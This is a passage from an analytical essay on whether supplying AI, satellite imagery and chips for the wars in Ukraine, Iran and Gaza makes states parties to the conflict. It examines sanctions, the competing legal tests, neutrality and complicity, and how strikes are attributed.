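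But the legal case against MizarVision looks stretched. The State Department listed it for giving Iran services or assistance related to arms, while the only conduct in the fact sheet is publishing pictures that anyone could see. Western companies and researchers publish similar pictures of Russian and Iranian bases, and if the danger comes from the picture, it hardly matters whether the publisher is Chinese. Washington seems to have noticed that the problem isn't limited to Chinese firms. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the US government was asking private satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East in case Iran used them against American troops.

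Sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with the company. That hurts a company with American customers or bank accounts but does little to one that sells mainly in China. EurAsian Times writes that MizarVision was flaunting its sanctions, and IBTimes UK reports that one of the firms used them in a hiring advertisement. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in early June Chang Guang published satellite photographs of the Californian headquarters of Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia, and called the images "routine satellite news".

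Chang Guang's history is the best evidence that sanctions failed to stop the supply. If the American accusations are true, the company helped the Houthis and then Iran after the United States had already sanctioned it over Russia.

### The strike on Muwaffaq Salti

On 17 July 2026, Iranian ballistic missiles hit living quarters at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding four. In September, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) reports that the officials called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support for Iran had cost American lives. The officials would not name the suppliers and did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement.

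The images may well have helped. A recent, detailed picture can show which buildings are in use and where aircraft are parked, and one taken after a strike shows what to hit again. But Iran also had its own satellites, informants and intelligence from Russia, and the base was already publicly known. Ynetnews illustrates its article with prewar photographs of it by the American company Planet Labs. The officials' finding is therefore stronger evidence that Iran used Chinese images than that the soldiers would have lived without them.

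Raw Story's *Damning report finds China helped Iran kill 3 soldiers* (2026) summarises a later CNN report in which four sources described similar intelligence assessments. These may be the same assessments the Journal's sources had seen, so CNN's report may not independently confirm the Journal's. *As Trump Courts Xi, Pressure Mounts To Confront China* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that Gawdat Bahgat, a professor at the Pentagon's National Defense University, warned against treating the allegations as established fact.

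An American sanctions notice shows how the images may have reached the missile crews. On 24 August the State Department listed Dadenegar, an Iranian "startup studio", for helping Iran's military with targeting and damage assessment, partly with commercial Chinese images. This second U.S. State Department *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not connect Dadenegar to the strike in Jordan, but it suggests that a Chinese seller might have dealt with what looked like a technology company. Spacety's alleged customer was similarly a Russian technology firm, not Wagner itself.

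Beijing rejected the allegations and demanded evidence. According to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry accused "certain parties" of trying to drag China into the conflict, while the embassy in Washington said that cooperation with Iran complied with international law. China could still make the embassy's argument if the sales were confirmed.

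President Trump showed little interest in the accusation. "They basically do what we do," he told reporters on 13 September, according to Reuters' *Trump downplays report China entities helped Iran before attack* (2026). He was talking about spying, though the sales to Iran are much more like American support for Ukraine. But the United States has officially given Ukraine the locations of Russian forces for years, whereas nobody has shown that the Chinese government ordered or approved the sales.

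### American AI modules in Russian drones

Nvidia's Jetson is a computer about the size of a bank card, made for robots, cameras and small vehicles. It can run image-recognition software without an internet connection, so it suits drones that have to work under jamming. A developer kit cost $249 at the end of 2024.

Investigators find these modules by taking apart drones that crashed or failed to explode and reading the markings on the circuit boards. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported a Jetson TX2 in the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, described a newer drone, the V2U, that had a Jetson Orin inside a Chinese-made mini-computer. That month a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, reported an Orin in a modified Shahed that also carried a thermal camera.

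In the Lancet, the module probably supports terminal guidance. The HUR says the V2U's computer does more than this, navigating by camera, and that it can find and select targets by itself. The markings on a board cannot prove that the drone selects its own targets, because the same module could run either a simple tracker or target-selection software. The HUR also has an interest in making Russian drones sound both dangerous and dependent on Western parts.

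Nvidia suspended sales to Russia in March 2022 and says it will stop dealing with any customer that breaks US export law by sending Nvidia products there. Russia could have bought a TX2 lawfully before the invasion, since the module dates from 2017. The Orin went on sale only after Nvidia had left the Russian market, so the modules in the newer drones must have come through someone else. One possible route, judging by the V2U's mini-computer, is that a Chinese manufacturer buys the module legally, builds it into its own product and sells that to a reseller, who ships it to Russia. No public record shows how the particular modules that Ukraine recovered got there.

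American officials have mostly targeted the resellers. They and their allies publish a list of the goods that Russia most wants for its weapons, so that exporters check unusual orders more closely. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of controlled goods to eight addresses in Hong Kong, where shell companies kept reappearing under new names. In September 2024, however, a Senate subcommittee criticised four American chipmakers, though not Nvidia, for doing too little to check where their distributors' goods ended up. The US government is not known to have accused Nvidia of breaking export law over the drones.

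### Licensed, tolerated and diverted supply

Auterion's guidance kits for Ukraine and the Jetson module in a Russian drone do similar work, and both come from American companies. But the Pentagon paid for Auterion's kits, and the company can keep improving the software for its customer. In the Russian case, Washington had banned the export, Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia, and someone either hid the module's destination from them or did not care where it went. Nobody could reasonably conclude from such a module that the United States is backing Russia. Ukraine does not draw that conclusion and asks instead for tighter controls.

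Diversion is still a poor excuse if it goes on for years. A government that knew which reseller was supplying Russian drone factories and did not act would be tolerating the trade, even if its export rules banned it.

The Chinese image companies fall somewhere between these two cases. According to the United States, they collected images at Iran's request, supplied them or put them online, so no smuggling was involved. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered or licensed this, so the sales are not equivalent to the Pentagon's contract with Auterion. However, Washington says it has warned Beijing repeatedly. China can dispute the evidence, but after such warnings it can hardly claim ignorance, especially since Chang Guang has official shareholders. China appears to have tolerated the sales, though that conclusion depends on accepting the American intelligence.

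### Sanctions without a threat of force

American officials have not publicly threatened to attack a Chinese satellite company, its satellites or China over the images. The May fact sheet's strongest wording is that the targeting of American service members "will not go unanswered", and the response it announces is financial. AFP's *Trump downplays report China gave Iran intel before deadly strike* (2026) reports that Trump had warned Beijing not to sell weapons to Iran, but that warning was not a threat of war.

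The critics in Congress also wanted pressure rather than force. CBS News' *Slotkin urges Trump to press Xi* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin asked Trump to make the images a "centerpiece" of his talks with President Xi Jinping. Raufoglu writes that 19 Democratic senators accused Trump of failing to hold Xi accountable. Trump did not mention Iran in his public remarks when he received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Five days later the United States announced sanctions on 13 people and organisations, some of them in China, for helping Iran obtain weapons and components, according to Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (2026).

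Western governments have not called China a participant in either war. NATO came closest in July 2024, when its leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine. This was a serious accusation against the Chinese state, mainly over parts and materials for Russia's arms industry, but it described China as helping Russia rather than taking part in the war. Ukraine has alleged more direct involvement. In October 2025 an official of its foreign intelligence service said China was giving Russia satellite data for missile strikes, which the Kremlin denied. Kyiv still did not treat China as an enemy in the war, and doing so would have put Ukraine's drone industry at risk because it depends on Chinese components.

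The United States and Russia differ most clearly in how they use addresses. Exporters had to apply for licences after Washington listed eight Hong Kong addresses. After Moscow listed the addresses of 21 drone companies in Europe and beyond, a former Russian president called them potential targets. Russia has not bombed any of them, so the difference so far is mostly in the threats.

### Whether this is only respect for China's power

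One objection is that the United States holds back because China has nuclear weapons and a huge economy, and would treat a weaker supplier much more harshly. The Houthi case gives this some support. On 17 March 2025, Trump wrote that he would treat every shot the Houthis fired as if Iran had fired it, and that Iran would suffer the consequences. A month later, his State Department accused a Chinese company of directly supporting Houthi attacks but made no similar threat. Iran deserved more blame because it had given the Houthis missiles, training and money, but it is still hard to believe that Trump would have threatened China in the same way.

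But Washington also relies on sanctions when the suppliers come from much weaker countries. The May measures covered companies in Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, according to Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), and the September measures covered some in Pakistan. In 2023 Washington sanctioned Spacety's Luxembourg subsidiary as well as its Chinese parent, and nobody suggested that Luxembourg had joined Russia's war. Sanctions look like the ordinary American response to private suppliers, whatever the size of their home state.

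China's power probably explains more about how Washington treats the Chinese government. Trump wanted a good summit, and the officials who spoke to the Journal were careful not to accuse Beijing. Mary Kissel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Raufoglu that failing to punish Chinese entities would show Beijing it could play by "a different set of rules". Her complaint would be stronger if the United States had used force against a weaker state just because one of its companies sold images or chips, but there is no known example. Nor is there a known case of a company from a small country without allies supplying the images for a strike that killed Americans, which is the case that would test whether the United States holds back on principle.

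## When supplying AI makes a state a party to the war

Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, whether a state is a party to a war depends on what it does, even if it denies being one. The US government does not call China a party to the war with Iran, and Russian officials have since 2022 called NATO states participants in the war in Ukraine, but neither position settles the legal question.

No treaty specifies how much help makes a state a party to a war, so lawyers have derived tests from the wider law of war and from how states behaved in past conflicts. Under all of these tests, selling software does not make a state a party. The tests differ on whether supplying intelligence on targets does, and when a state supplies an AI system, it can be hard to tell which of the two it is doing.

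### What changes when a state becomes a party

Once a state is a party, its soldiers become lawful targets under the law of war, and it must take constant care to spare civilians. Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) argue in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* that this duty also covers operations a state runs with a partner. For example, a state that helped Ukraine find targets might have to tell it about a school next to one of them.

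Becoming a party to a war is not illegal in itself, and it does not give the enemy a right to attack. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A state that joins the victim of an invasion is helping it to defend itself, so the invader cannot claim self-defence against either of them. If the United States were a party to the war and Russia bombed the American garrison in Wiesbaden, Russia would still violate the Charter, but its pilots would not commit a war crime merely by attacking American soldiers.

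The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2025) explains that the label "proxy war" has no legal effect of its own. The legal test for an armed group such as Hamas is whether an outside state has "overall control" of it. Supplying weapons and money is not enough, because the state must also coordinate the group's military activity or help plan it.

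### The competing tests

Wentker and colleagues set two requirements for a state to become a party to an existing war. Its acts must be directly connected to hostilities, meaning the acts that harm the enemy, and it must coordinate those acts with a state that is already fighting. To meet either requirement, the state must know the relevant facts, including how its partner uses the help. It can become a party without using force itself or wanting to be one. In 2003 the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as fellow parties to its war against Iraq, partly because they had let American forces attack from their territory.

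Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point and Reading, proposed a different test in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022). He asks whether the supporting state intends to contribute to a specific operation, how much its help benefits that operation, how integral the help is, and how soon the recipient uses it. Providing the precise location of a target would count, unlike general information about Russian plans or morale. A warning that let Ukrainian forces escape a particular Russian strike would also count, so even purely defensive help could make a state a party.

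The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) designed its test for outside states that join a war against an armed group. The test requires that a conflict already exist, and that the outside state officially decide to support one side and take actions related to the fighting. The ICRC distinguishes support that directly affects the enemy's ability to operate from support that only builds up the recipient's forces. One of its lawyers, Tristan Ferraro, counts intelligence as direct support when the recipient uses it immediately. The ICRC has said only that similar reasoning "could apply" to wars between states, so the test fits help for Israel against Hamas better than help for Ukraine against Russia.

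Schmitt also discusses an older, narrower view from Christopher Greenwood, later a judge at the International Court of Justice. Greenwood wrote that support makes a state a party to the war only if it is closely related in space and time to the harm, and that intelligence support would not do so. Schmitt accepts the requirement of a close relation to the harm but argues that intelligence support can make a state a party.

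Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, doubts that the law draws a precise line. He argues that deciding who is a party involves unstated value judgements about how close the help must be to the harm. Wentker, in *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, largely concedes this and adds that general theories of causation were of little use. The tests are therefore proposals, and Schmitt says his will remain one unless states adopt it.

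### From an export licence to a joint strike

The table applies each test to five kinds of help, and assumes that the supplier state itself provides the help.

| What the state does | Wentker and colleagues | Schmitt | ICRC | Greenwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses a sale | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party |
| Hosts military data | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
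| Tunes a model on battlefield data | Not unless for a particular operation | Not unless for a particular operation | Depends on how directly it affects the enemy | Usually not |
| Passes coordinates in real time | Probably a party | A party if it intends to help an attack | A party if the recipient uses them at once | Not a party |
| Jointly approves a strike | A party | A party | A party | Probably a party |

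A sale is the easiest form of supply to classify. In a 2024 opinion paper, the ICRC states that neither selling nor donating military equipment starts an armed conflict between the supplier and the recipient's enemy. Wentker applies the same reasoning to decision-support systems, because the software harms nobody until somebody uses it.

Hosting an ally's data or software is most like letting the ally use territory. According to Wentker and colleagues, a state does not become a party to a war by letting warplanes fly through its airspace, but it may become one by letting an ally launch specific attacks from its soil. Storing an archive of phone calls in the Netherlands is closer to opening airspace. Hosting a server that steered drones during a raid would be closer to allowing an attack from the state's soil, but the state would have to know about it and cooperate.

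Tuning a model resembles training soldiers. Wentker and colleagues consider general combat training, or lessons in using a weapon, too remote from the harm. Improving an interception model with Ukraine's records of Shahed flights seems similarly remote. But if a supplier state's engineers retuned route-planning software overnight to get one raid past one air-defence battery, their work would be part of planning that attack. The ICRC's distinction is harder to apply to software, since a weekly update may both build up an army and affect the next day's fighting.

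#### Coordinates and the decision to strike

The tests differ most over the sharing of coordinates. Schmitt requires an intention to help a particular operation, while Wentker and colleagues require only knowledge. In April 2022 Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser Moskva. American officials told NBC that they had confirmed the ship's identity and location for Ukraine without knowing that Ukraine would attack. If that is true, neither test makes the United States a party to the war because of the sinking. But a state might send the locations of Russian radars every day, knowing that Ukraine hits them within the hour. It could still deny any intention to help with a particular attack, but few lawyers would believe the denial after repeated strikes.

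Lawyers also disagree about how much the supplier must share in the decision to strike. In *At War?*, Wentker (2022) required coordination close enough to allow the supplier to be involved in decision-making. The 2024 paper is less demanding, since it treats locating and verifying a target as part of the military operation against it. The Pentagon relied on the stricter view in May 2022, when its spokesman said the United States did not take part in Ukraine's targeting decisions.

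Wentker thinks that whether supplying AI makes a state a party to the war depends mainly on who operates the system. If American soldiers run targeting software and send Ukraine the results for a specific operation, this is ordinary intelligence sharing and can make the United States a party. If Ukrainians run the same software and get the same coordinates, the United States has only supplied a tool. By this test, PRISMA is a supplied tool even if Palantir wrote all of its code, because the HUR operates it. The reported American help with the route, altitude and timing of raids on energy sites is much closer to participation.

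Wentker and colleagues say that routine intelligence under a standing agreement does not make a state a party to the war, while intelligence on specific targets may. Automation makes this distinction less clear, because a permanent automatic feed of target coordinates would be both routine and target-specific. Wentker suggests that where software makes the individual decisions, lawyers may have to give more weight to the decision to deploy it. In that case, one official who switched on the feed could make a state a party through thousands of later releases of coordinates that nobody reviewed.

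#### Companies and their governments

A company's actions do not by themselves make its government a party to a war. The ICRC's opinion paper states that private persons who are not acting on behalf of a state cannot start a conflict between states. If Shield AI employees flew drones on Ukrainian missions, that would make the United States a party only if it had instructed, directed or controlled them.

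Starshield is a harder case because Musk says the US government controls its use. Wentker and colleagues think refuelling combat aircraft during a specific operation could make a state a party to the war, and a signal that steers a drone into a depot is at least as close to the harm. But the network carries traffic for many users, and the US government may know nothing about a particular strike, in which case it probably does not meet the test.

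The strongest case that the United States took part in the war rests on Wiesbaden, where officers passed on coordinates, vetted strikes and helped to plan attacks in Crimea. Under Schmitt's test and that of Wentker and colleagues, this very probably made the United States a party for at least part of the war. Calling the coordinates "points of interest" would not change that, because both tests depend on conduct. Schmitt wrote in May 2022 that states sharing such intelligence had "arguably" become parties. He was tentative partly because few details were public then, but many have come out since.

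A party can also leave a war by reducing its help, but Wentker and colleagues say the change should last. The March 2025 suspension would hardly have been long enough.

### Whether the old rule on private exports survives

The law of neutrality is a separate body of law that covers what a state outside the war owes to both sides. The Hague Conventions of 1907 bar a neutral state from supplying war material, but they don't require it to stop private companies from exporting such material or from letting belligerents use their telegraph cables or wireless equipment. If the state restricts these activities, it must apply the restrictions equally to both sides and ensure that the companies that own the communications equipment do the same. If the telegraph rule extends to satellite internet, SpaceX's decision to disconnect Russian troops while keeping Ukrainian ones online would be a problem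 for American neutrality.

It was easier to separate a government from its arms makers in 1907 than it is now, when many military exports need a licence. The German scholar Michael Bothe has argued that permission to export is itself unneutral help. Others reply that a licence only lifts a ban and leaves the sale private. Bothe's view seems more realistic for an armed drone, because officials examine the product and the customer before they approve the sale. It is less convincing for ordinary cloud services, which often need no individual licence.

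Government funding matters more than an export licence. When the Pentagon pays Auterion for guidance kits for Ukraine, the United States is supplying war material through a contractor, and the private-export rule cannot cover that. A government's power to stop a sale changes little, because the rule has always allowed governments to permit private exports they could have stopped.

During the Iran–Iraq war, Kuwait breached its neutrality by giving Iraq money and logistical help and reportedly opening its airspace to Iraqi combat aircraft, yet only Iran considered Kuwait a party to the war. Wentker and colleagues point out that the law of neutrality exists to contain wars and would spread them if every breach made another state a party. The law applies only to wars between states. Israel's war in Gaza is usually seen as a war against armed groups, and on that view the 1907 rules do not restrict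 help for Israel there, though they could apply to its wars with Iran.

### Qualified neutrality and its critics

Supporters of "qualified neutrality" argue that a state may help the victim of aggression without joining the war. The 1907 rules date from a time when states could lawfully go to war to pursue their interests. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and then the UN Charter outlawed such wars, so supporters argue that treating invader and victim alike would now help the invader. The United States used this argument in 1940 and 1941, before it entered the Second World War, to justify sending Britain destroyers and other war supplies. The US military's law of war manual still accepts qualified neutrality, and Schmitt thinks the doctrine can sometimes permit intelligence sharing.

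The main objection is that someone has to decide who the aggressor is. The Security Council could do so, but Russia can veto any resolution against itself. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression, which is strong evidence but not binding. Other wars are less clear. The United States and Israel attacked Iran first in February 2026, so China could use the American doctrine to defend supplying Iran with satellite images. The United States would answer that Iran was not the victim, and no court is likely to settle the dispute while the war lasts.

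It is also hard to show that states have accepted qualified neutrality as law. In *Party Status to Armed Conflict*, published on EJIL: Talk!, a British government lawyer writing in a personal capacity notes that few states have mentioned neutrality at all when explaining their support for Ukraine. The others may accept qualified neutrality, or they may think the UN Charter has made the whole law of neutrality irrelevant, a view Hofer (2023) also records.

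Collective self-defence is another justification, and probably a better one. Schmitt says it makes sharing intelligence with Ukraine lawful, even when the intelligence enables particular attacks. But Hofer points out that none of Ukraine's supporters had invoked the Charter's article on self-defence. They may have avoided it because it would sound like admitting that they were fighting.

### Complicity and the case of Gaza

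A state can be responsible for helping another to break the law without being a party to the war. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The Reiss Center on Law and Security (2023) notes that the International Court of Justice has recognised this rule as customary law. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, examines how much the assisting state must know, and argues that deliberately avoiding the facts should count as knowing them.

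Complicity depends on what the recipient does, so the same kind of help can be lawful in one war and unlawful in another. Schmitt sees nothing unlawful in giving Ukraine intelligence for its defence. But *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (Milanovic, Schmitt and Goodman, 2025) argues that other states must stop supplying intelligence for American strikes on boats.

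In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) accuses both states and the technology industry of complicity, and argues that AI spreads responsibility among designers, engineers, commanders and politicians until none of them bears full responsibility for a killing. That fairly describes how officials might try to avoid blame, but it would not work as a legal defence for a state. Wentker argues that a state whose forces carry out an algorithm's suggestion is responsible for the act, even if the software effectively made the decision. Radeljić is also careless about the technology, listing the air-defence system Iron Dome among tools that reportedly automate the selection of targets in Gaza.

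Anyone making a legal case that American AI makes the United States complicit would first have to show that Israel committed a wrongful act. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. An unlawful air strike would also be enough. The next step would be to show that an American service contributed significantly to the wrongful act, and no public evidence yet links one to a particular strike.

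The hardest step is to show that the American state provided the help. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are private companies. They may have their own liability, but Article 16 concerns aid from a government. Washington funds Israel's military and could restrict the companies, as those who blame it can point out. But funding an army does not show that the government bought the army's cloud services, and failing to stop a sale does not normally count as aid.

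Other rules require more of governments. The Geneva Conventions require every state to "ensure respect" for them, and the Genocide Convention requires states with influence over a possible perpetrator to try to prevent genocide. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined to order Germany to halt arms exports to Israel, but it refused to dismiss Nicaragua's case and reminded all states of their duties when they transfer weapons. That case concerned exports that a government had licensed, and it would be harder to hold a state responsible for a cloud subscription that needed no licence.

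The US government also has much more official knowledge of how Israel uses American bombs than of how it uses American AI. In May 2024 the Biden administration told Congress it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with the law of war. There is no comparable public finding about cloud or AI services. The case against the United States is therefore much stronger on the weapons it supplies itself, and AI currently adds little to it. That would change if documents showed that officials had arranged or paid for a particular service, knowing that Israel would use it in unlawful strikes.

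### The Taurus debate and Putin's warning

*Joining in Wars* (Articles of War, 2024) observes that governments supporting Ukraine have treated the threshold for becoming a party to the war as a political red line. In Germany, the debate was about who would program the Taurus, a cruise missile with a range of about 500 kilometres that follows a route planners load before launch. In February 2024, Chancellor Olaf Scholz refused to send it, saying that German soldiers must not be linked to the targets it hit and that Germany could not do what Britain and France were doing in "target control". His critics answered that Ukrainians could learn to program the missile themselves.

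On 1 March the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT published a recording of German air force officers discussing this problem. Training Ukrainians would take months, so the officers considered whether Germans could prepare the target data in the meantime. They also discussed sending the data through the missile's manufacturer, so that the German military would seem less directly involved.

Under Wentker and colleagues' test, delivering the missile and teaching Ukrainians to program it would not make Germany a party to the war, but preparing the data for an attack on a particular bridge probably would. Sending the data through the manufacturer would not change this if German officers had prepared it or told the company what to do. Scholz therefore had a sound legal reason to keep German soldiers away from the programming, but not to withhold the missile.

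In March 2022 the German parliament's research service had drawn the line differently, warning that a state that both supplied weapons and trained soldiers to use them could leave the safe area of non-participation. *Legal arguments and political cost*, a University of Birmingham post, considers whether Russia could lawfully attack German military sites if Germany delivered long-range missiles. Under Wentker and colleagues' analysis it could not, because delivering missiles does not make Germany a party, and Russia may not lawfully use force even against a party that helps Ukraine defend itself.

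Legal advice of this kind gives a government only limited protection. The British lawyer warns that a state's own analysis may have little value if its adversary sees the situation differently and acts on that view. Russia has seen it differently from the start. In spring 2022 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that NATO was going to war with Russia through a proxy, and Russia soon claimed that the United States was participating directly by coordinating and developing Ukraine's military operations.

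Vladimir Putin gave a more specific warning on 12 September 2024, while Western governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. He said permission would mean that NATO countries "are at war with Russia". He argued that Ukraine could not use the missiles without Western satellite intelligence, and that only NATO personnel could enter the flight missions. If that was true, his reasoning was close to that of the Western lawyers, who also treat help with specific targets as the important step. But the same reasoning should have applied to earlier missile strikes on Crimea, which Russia claims as its own, and Russia had not attacked a NATO state over those.

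Two months later President Biden gave permission. Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at a depot in Russia's Bryansk region on 19 November, and British Storm Shadows the next day. Also on the 19th, Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine under which Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. On the 21st Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Russia had warned the United States about half an hour beforehand. Putin said that Russia was entitled to strike military sites in countries whose weapons were used against it, but Russia did not strike any.

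*Moving red lines* suggests reading such legal arguments, valid or not, as messages to the enemy about causes and limits. Putin's warning makes more sense read this way. It may have discouraged some help, since Germany had still not sent Taurus missiles by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, went further, saying that NATO was already fighting Russia. No open attack on a NATO state followed either statement.

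Ukraine has also shown restraint toward Belarus, which let Russian forces invade from its territory in 2022. That probably made Belarus a party to the war under the test of Wentker and colleagues. Ukraine condemned Belarus but did not open a second front against it.

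## Who caused an AI-enabled strike, and what can be proved

Lawyers can apply the tests for joining a war only if they know who supplied what. When AI helped to plan a strike, that can be very hard to establish. The word "attribution" adds to the confusion because people use it for four different questions:

- What physically hit the target?
- Whose contribution made a difference?
- Whose act was it in law?
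- Whom does the victim accuse?

Different questions about who caused an AI-enabled strike can have answers that point to different countries, and some answers come much sooner than others. A government can accuse someone within an hour, but evidence about whose involvement made a difference to the strike may take months to appear or stay secret permanently.

### An imaginary strike on a refinery

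Suppose a Ukrainian drone flies 700 kilometres to a Russian refinery. It is aimed at a distillation column, the tower that separates crude oil into petrol, diesel and other products, but hits a canteen 60 metres away and kills nine workers. An American company had sold Ukraine satellite images of the refinery, and a foreign government had supplied the positions of Russian air-defence batteries. Another company's software proposed a route between the batteries, and a Ukrainian officer approved it. Over the last stretch, an onboard model steered the drone by comparing its camera's view with stored images.

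American help with raids on Russian energy sites is a real example of this kind of foreign intelligence. Three sources told the Financial Times that Washington was closely involved in every stage of the planning, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Intelligence Helps Ukraine Strike Russian Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Meduza's *FT* (2026) summarises a later report in which Ukrainian officials said that France had also helped map Russian air defences, and that the intelligence helped commanders decide "where to hit". Before each mission, engineers brief the drone operators on a refinery's most critical parts.

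The table gives rough estimates of when an investigator who works for neither side might obtain the evidence in the imaginary case.

| Contribution | Main evidence | Who holds it | When an outsider might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Orders and delivery records | The image company and its customer | Months, or never |
| Foreign intelligence | Messages between the two governments | Both governments | Months, through a leak |
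| Route planning | The contract and the software logs | The vendor and Ukraine | Months for the contract, probably never for the logs |
| The officer's approval | A log entry, messages, the officer's memory | Ukraine | Never, unless someone talks |
| Onboard guidance | Wreckage and chips, and telemetry (data the drone sent back in flight) | Russia has the wreckage, Ukraine the telemetry | Days for the chips, probably never for the telemetry |

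Each government could publish only the evidence that suits it. If Russian gunfire had knocked the drone off course just before it reached the column, for example, Moscow could show reporters the American chips and leave out the gunfire.

### What physically hit the target

Investigators can often trace a weapon's parts quickly from its wreckage. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examines the remains of Russian drones in Ukraine. It identified an Iranian company as the maker of two types of component. The company was not on any UN, EU or American sanctions list at the time. IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* describes an Austrian motion sensor that was shipped to Hong Kong in July 2024 and ended up in a Russian drone at the front. By March 2026, a public Ukrainian database listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian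 weapons, according to DroneXL (2026). Some parts still cannot be identified. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that Ukrainian investigators could not identify two of the drone's chips.

The investigation of the worst known AI-assisted strike on civilians in 2026 also began with physical evidence. On 28 February, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By 11 March, video and photographs of missile parts pointed to American Tomahawks, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). This was a direct American attack, not part of a proxy war, but the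 US military had used Palantir's Maven to prepare it.

Software is much harder to trace than a Tomahawk missile. The missile carries serial numbers, and its maker keeps records of who bought it, but copying a guidance model leaves nothing missing from anyone's inventory. A crash may destroy the drone's copy, or encryption may make it unreadable. Even a readable copy may not identify a vendor, because Ukrainian engineers often build on open-source computer-vision software, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. If the vendor updates the model every week, investigators also need to know which version the drone was using.

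Hardware gives only indirect clues to what the software did. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered Russian drone with a camera and an onboard computer but no visible control antenna. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, inferred that it could navigate and find targets without an operator. That is plausible, but the missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone by an ordinary radio link, and a person may already have chosen the target.

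The route-planning software in the refinery example ran on the ground, so the wreckage would contain no trace of it. Russian radar records might show that the drone had flown between three batteries, but an experienced human navigator could have planned the same route.

### Whose contribution made a difference

To judge a company's part in a strike, it is more sensible to ask whether the planners used its images and whether the plan depended on them than to ask whether the strike would have happened without them. If two companies sell equally good images of the refinery, Ukraine could have replaced either company's images with the other's, so the strike would have happened without either company and neither would count as having mattered. Finding out which images the planners used and relied on requires their own files.

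Even with the files, the answer may only be a probability. Suppose the map of air-defence positions raises a drone's chance of reaching the refinery from 10 to 25 per cent. With the map, 25 of every 100 drones arrive, and 10 of those would have arrived anyway. If the map never made a drone's chances worse, there is a 60 per cent chance that any one successful drone got through because of it, which might satisfy a historian but would not satisfy a prosecutor.

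Ukraine's real campaign against Russian refineries raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ukrainska Pravda's *US helping Ukraine bypass Russian air defences* (2026) reports an elevenfold rise in strikes on refineries. American intelligence played a part, but analysts also credited higher drone production and better management. Nobody outside the two governments can say how large the increase would have been without American intelligence.

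A contribution can also be decisive for the raid but have no bearing on the deaths. The air-defence map might have got the drone to the refinery, but it doesn't explain why the drone hit the canteen. The satellite image might have been out of date, the guidance model might have confused two shapes in the smoke, or shrapnel might have bent a wing. An investigator would need the telemetry and the stored reference images to tell which happened, and Ukraine would have both.

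### How much the officer decided

A log might show that the officer approved the route at 2.14 a.m., eleven seconds after the software proposed it, but not whether he would have chosen that route himself. He may also have had few options. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which the software presents only the best target, so the approval reveals almost nothing about how the commander would have judged the others.

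Recent military experiments found less automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's advice, than many critics expected. These critics assume that officers simply approve what the machine proposes. Psychologists call the opposite error, rejecting advice worth taking, algorithm aversion.

The largest of these studies tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the software than from a human intelligence officer, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

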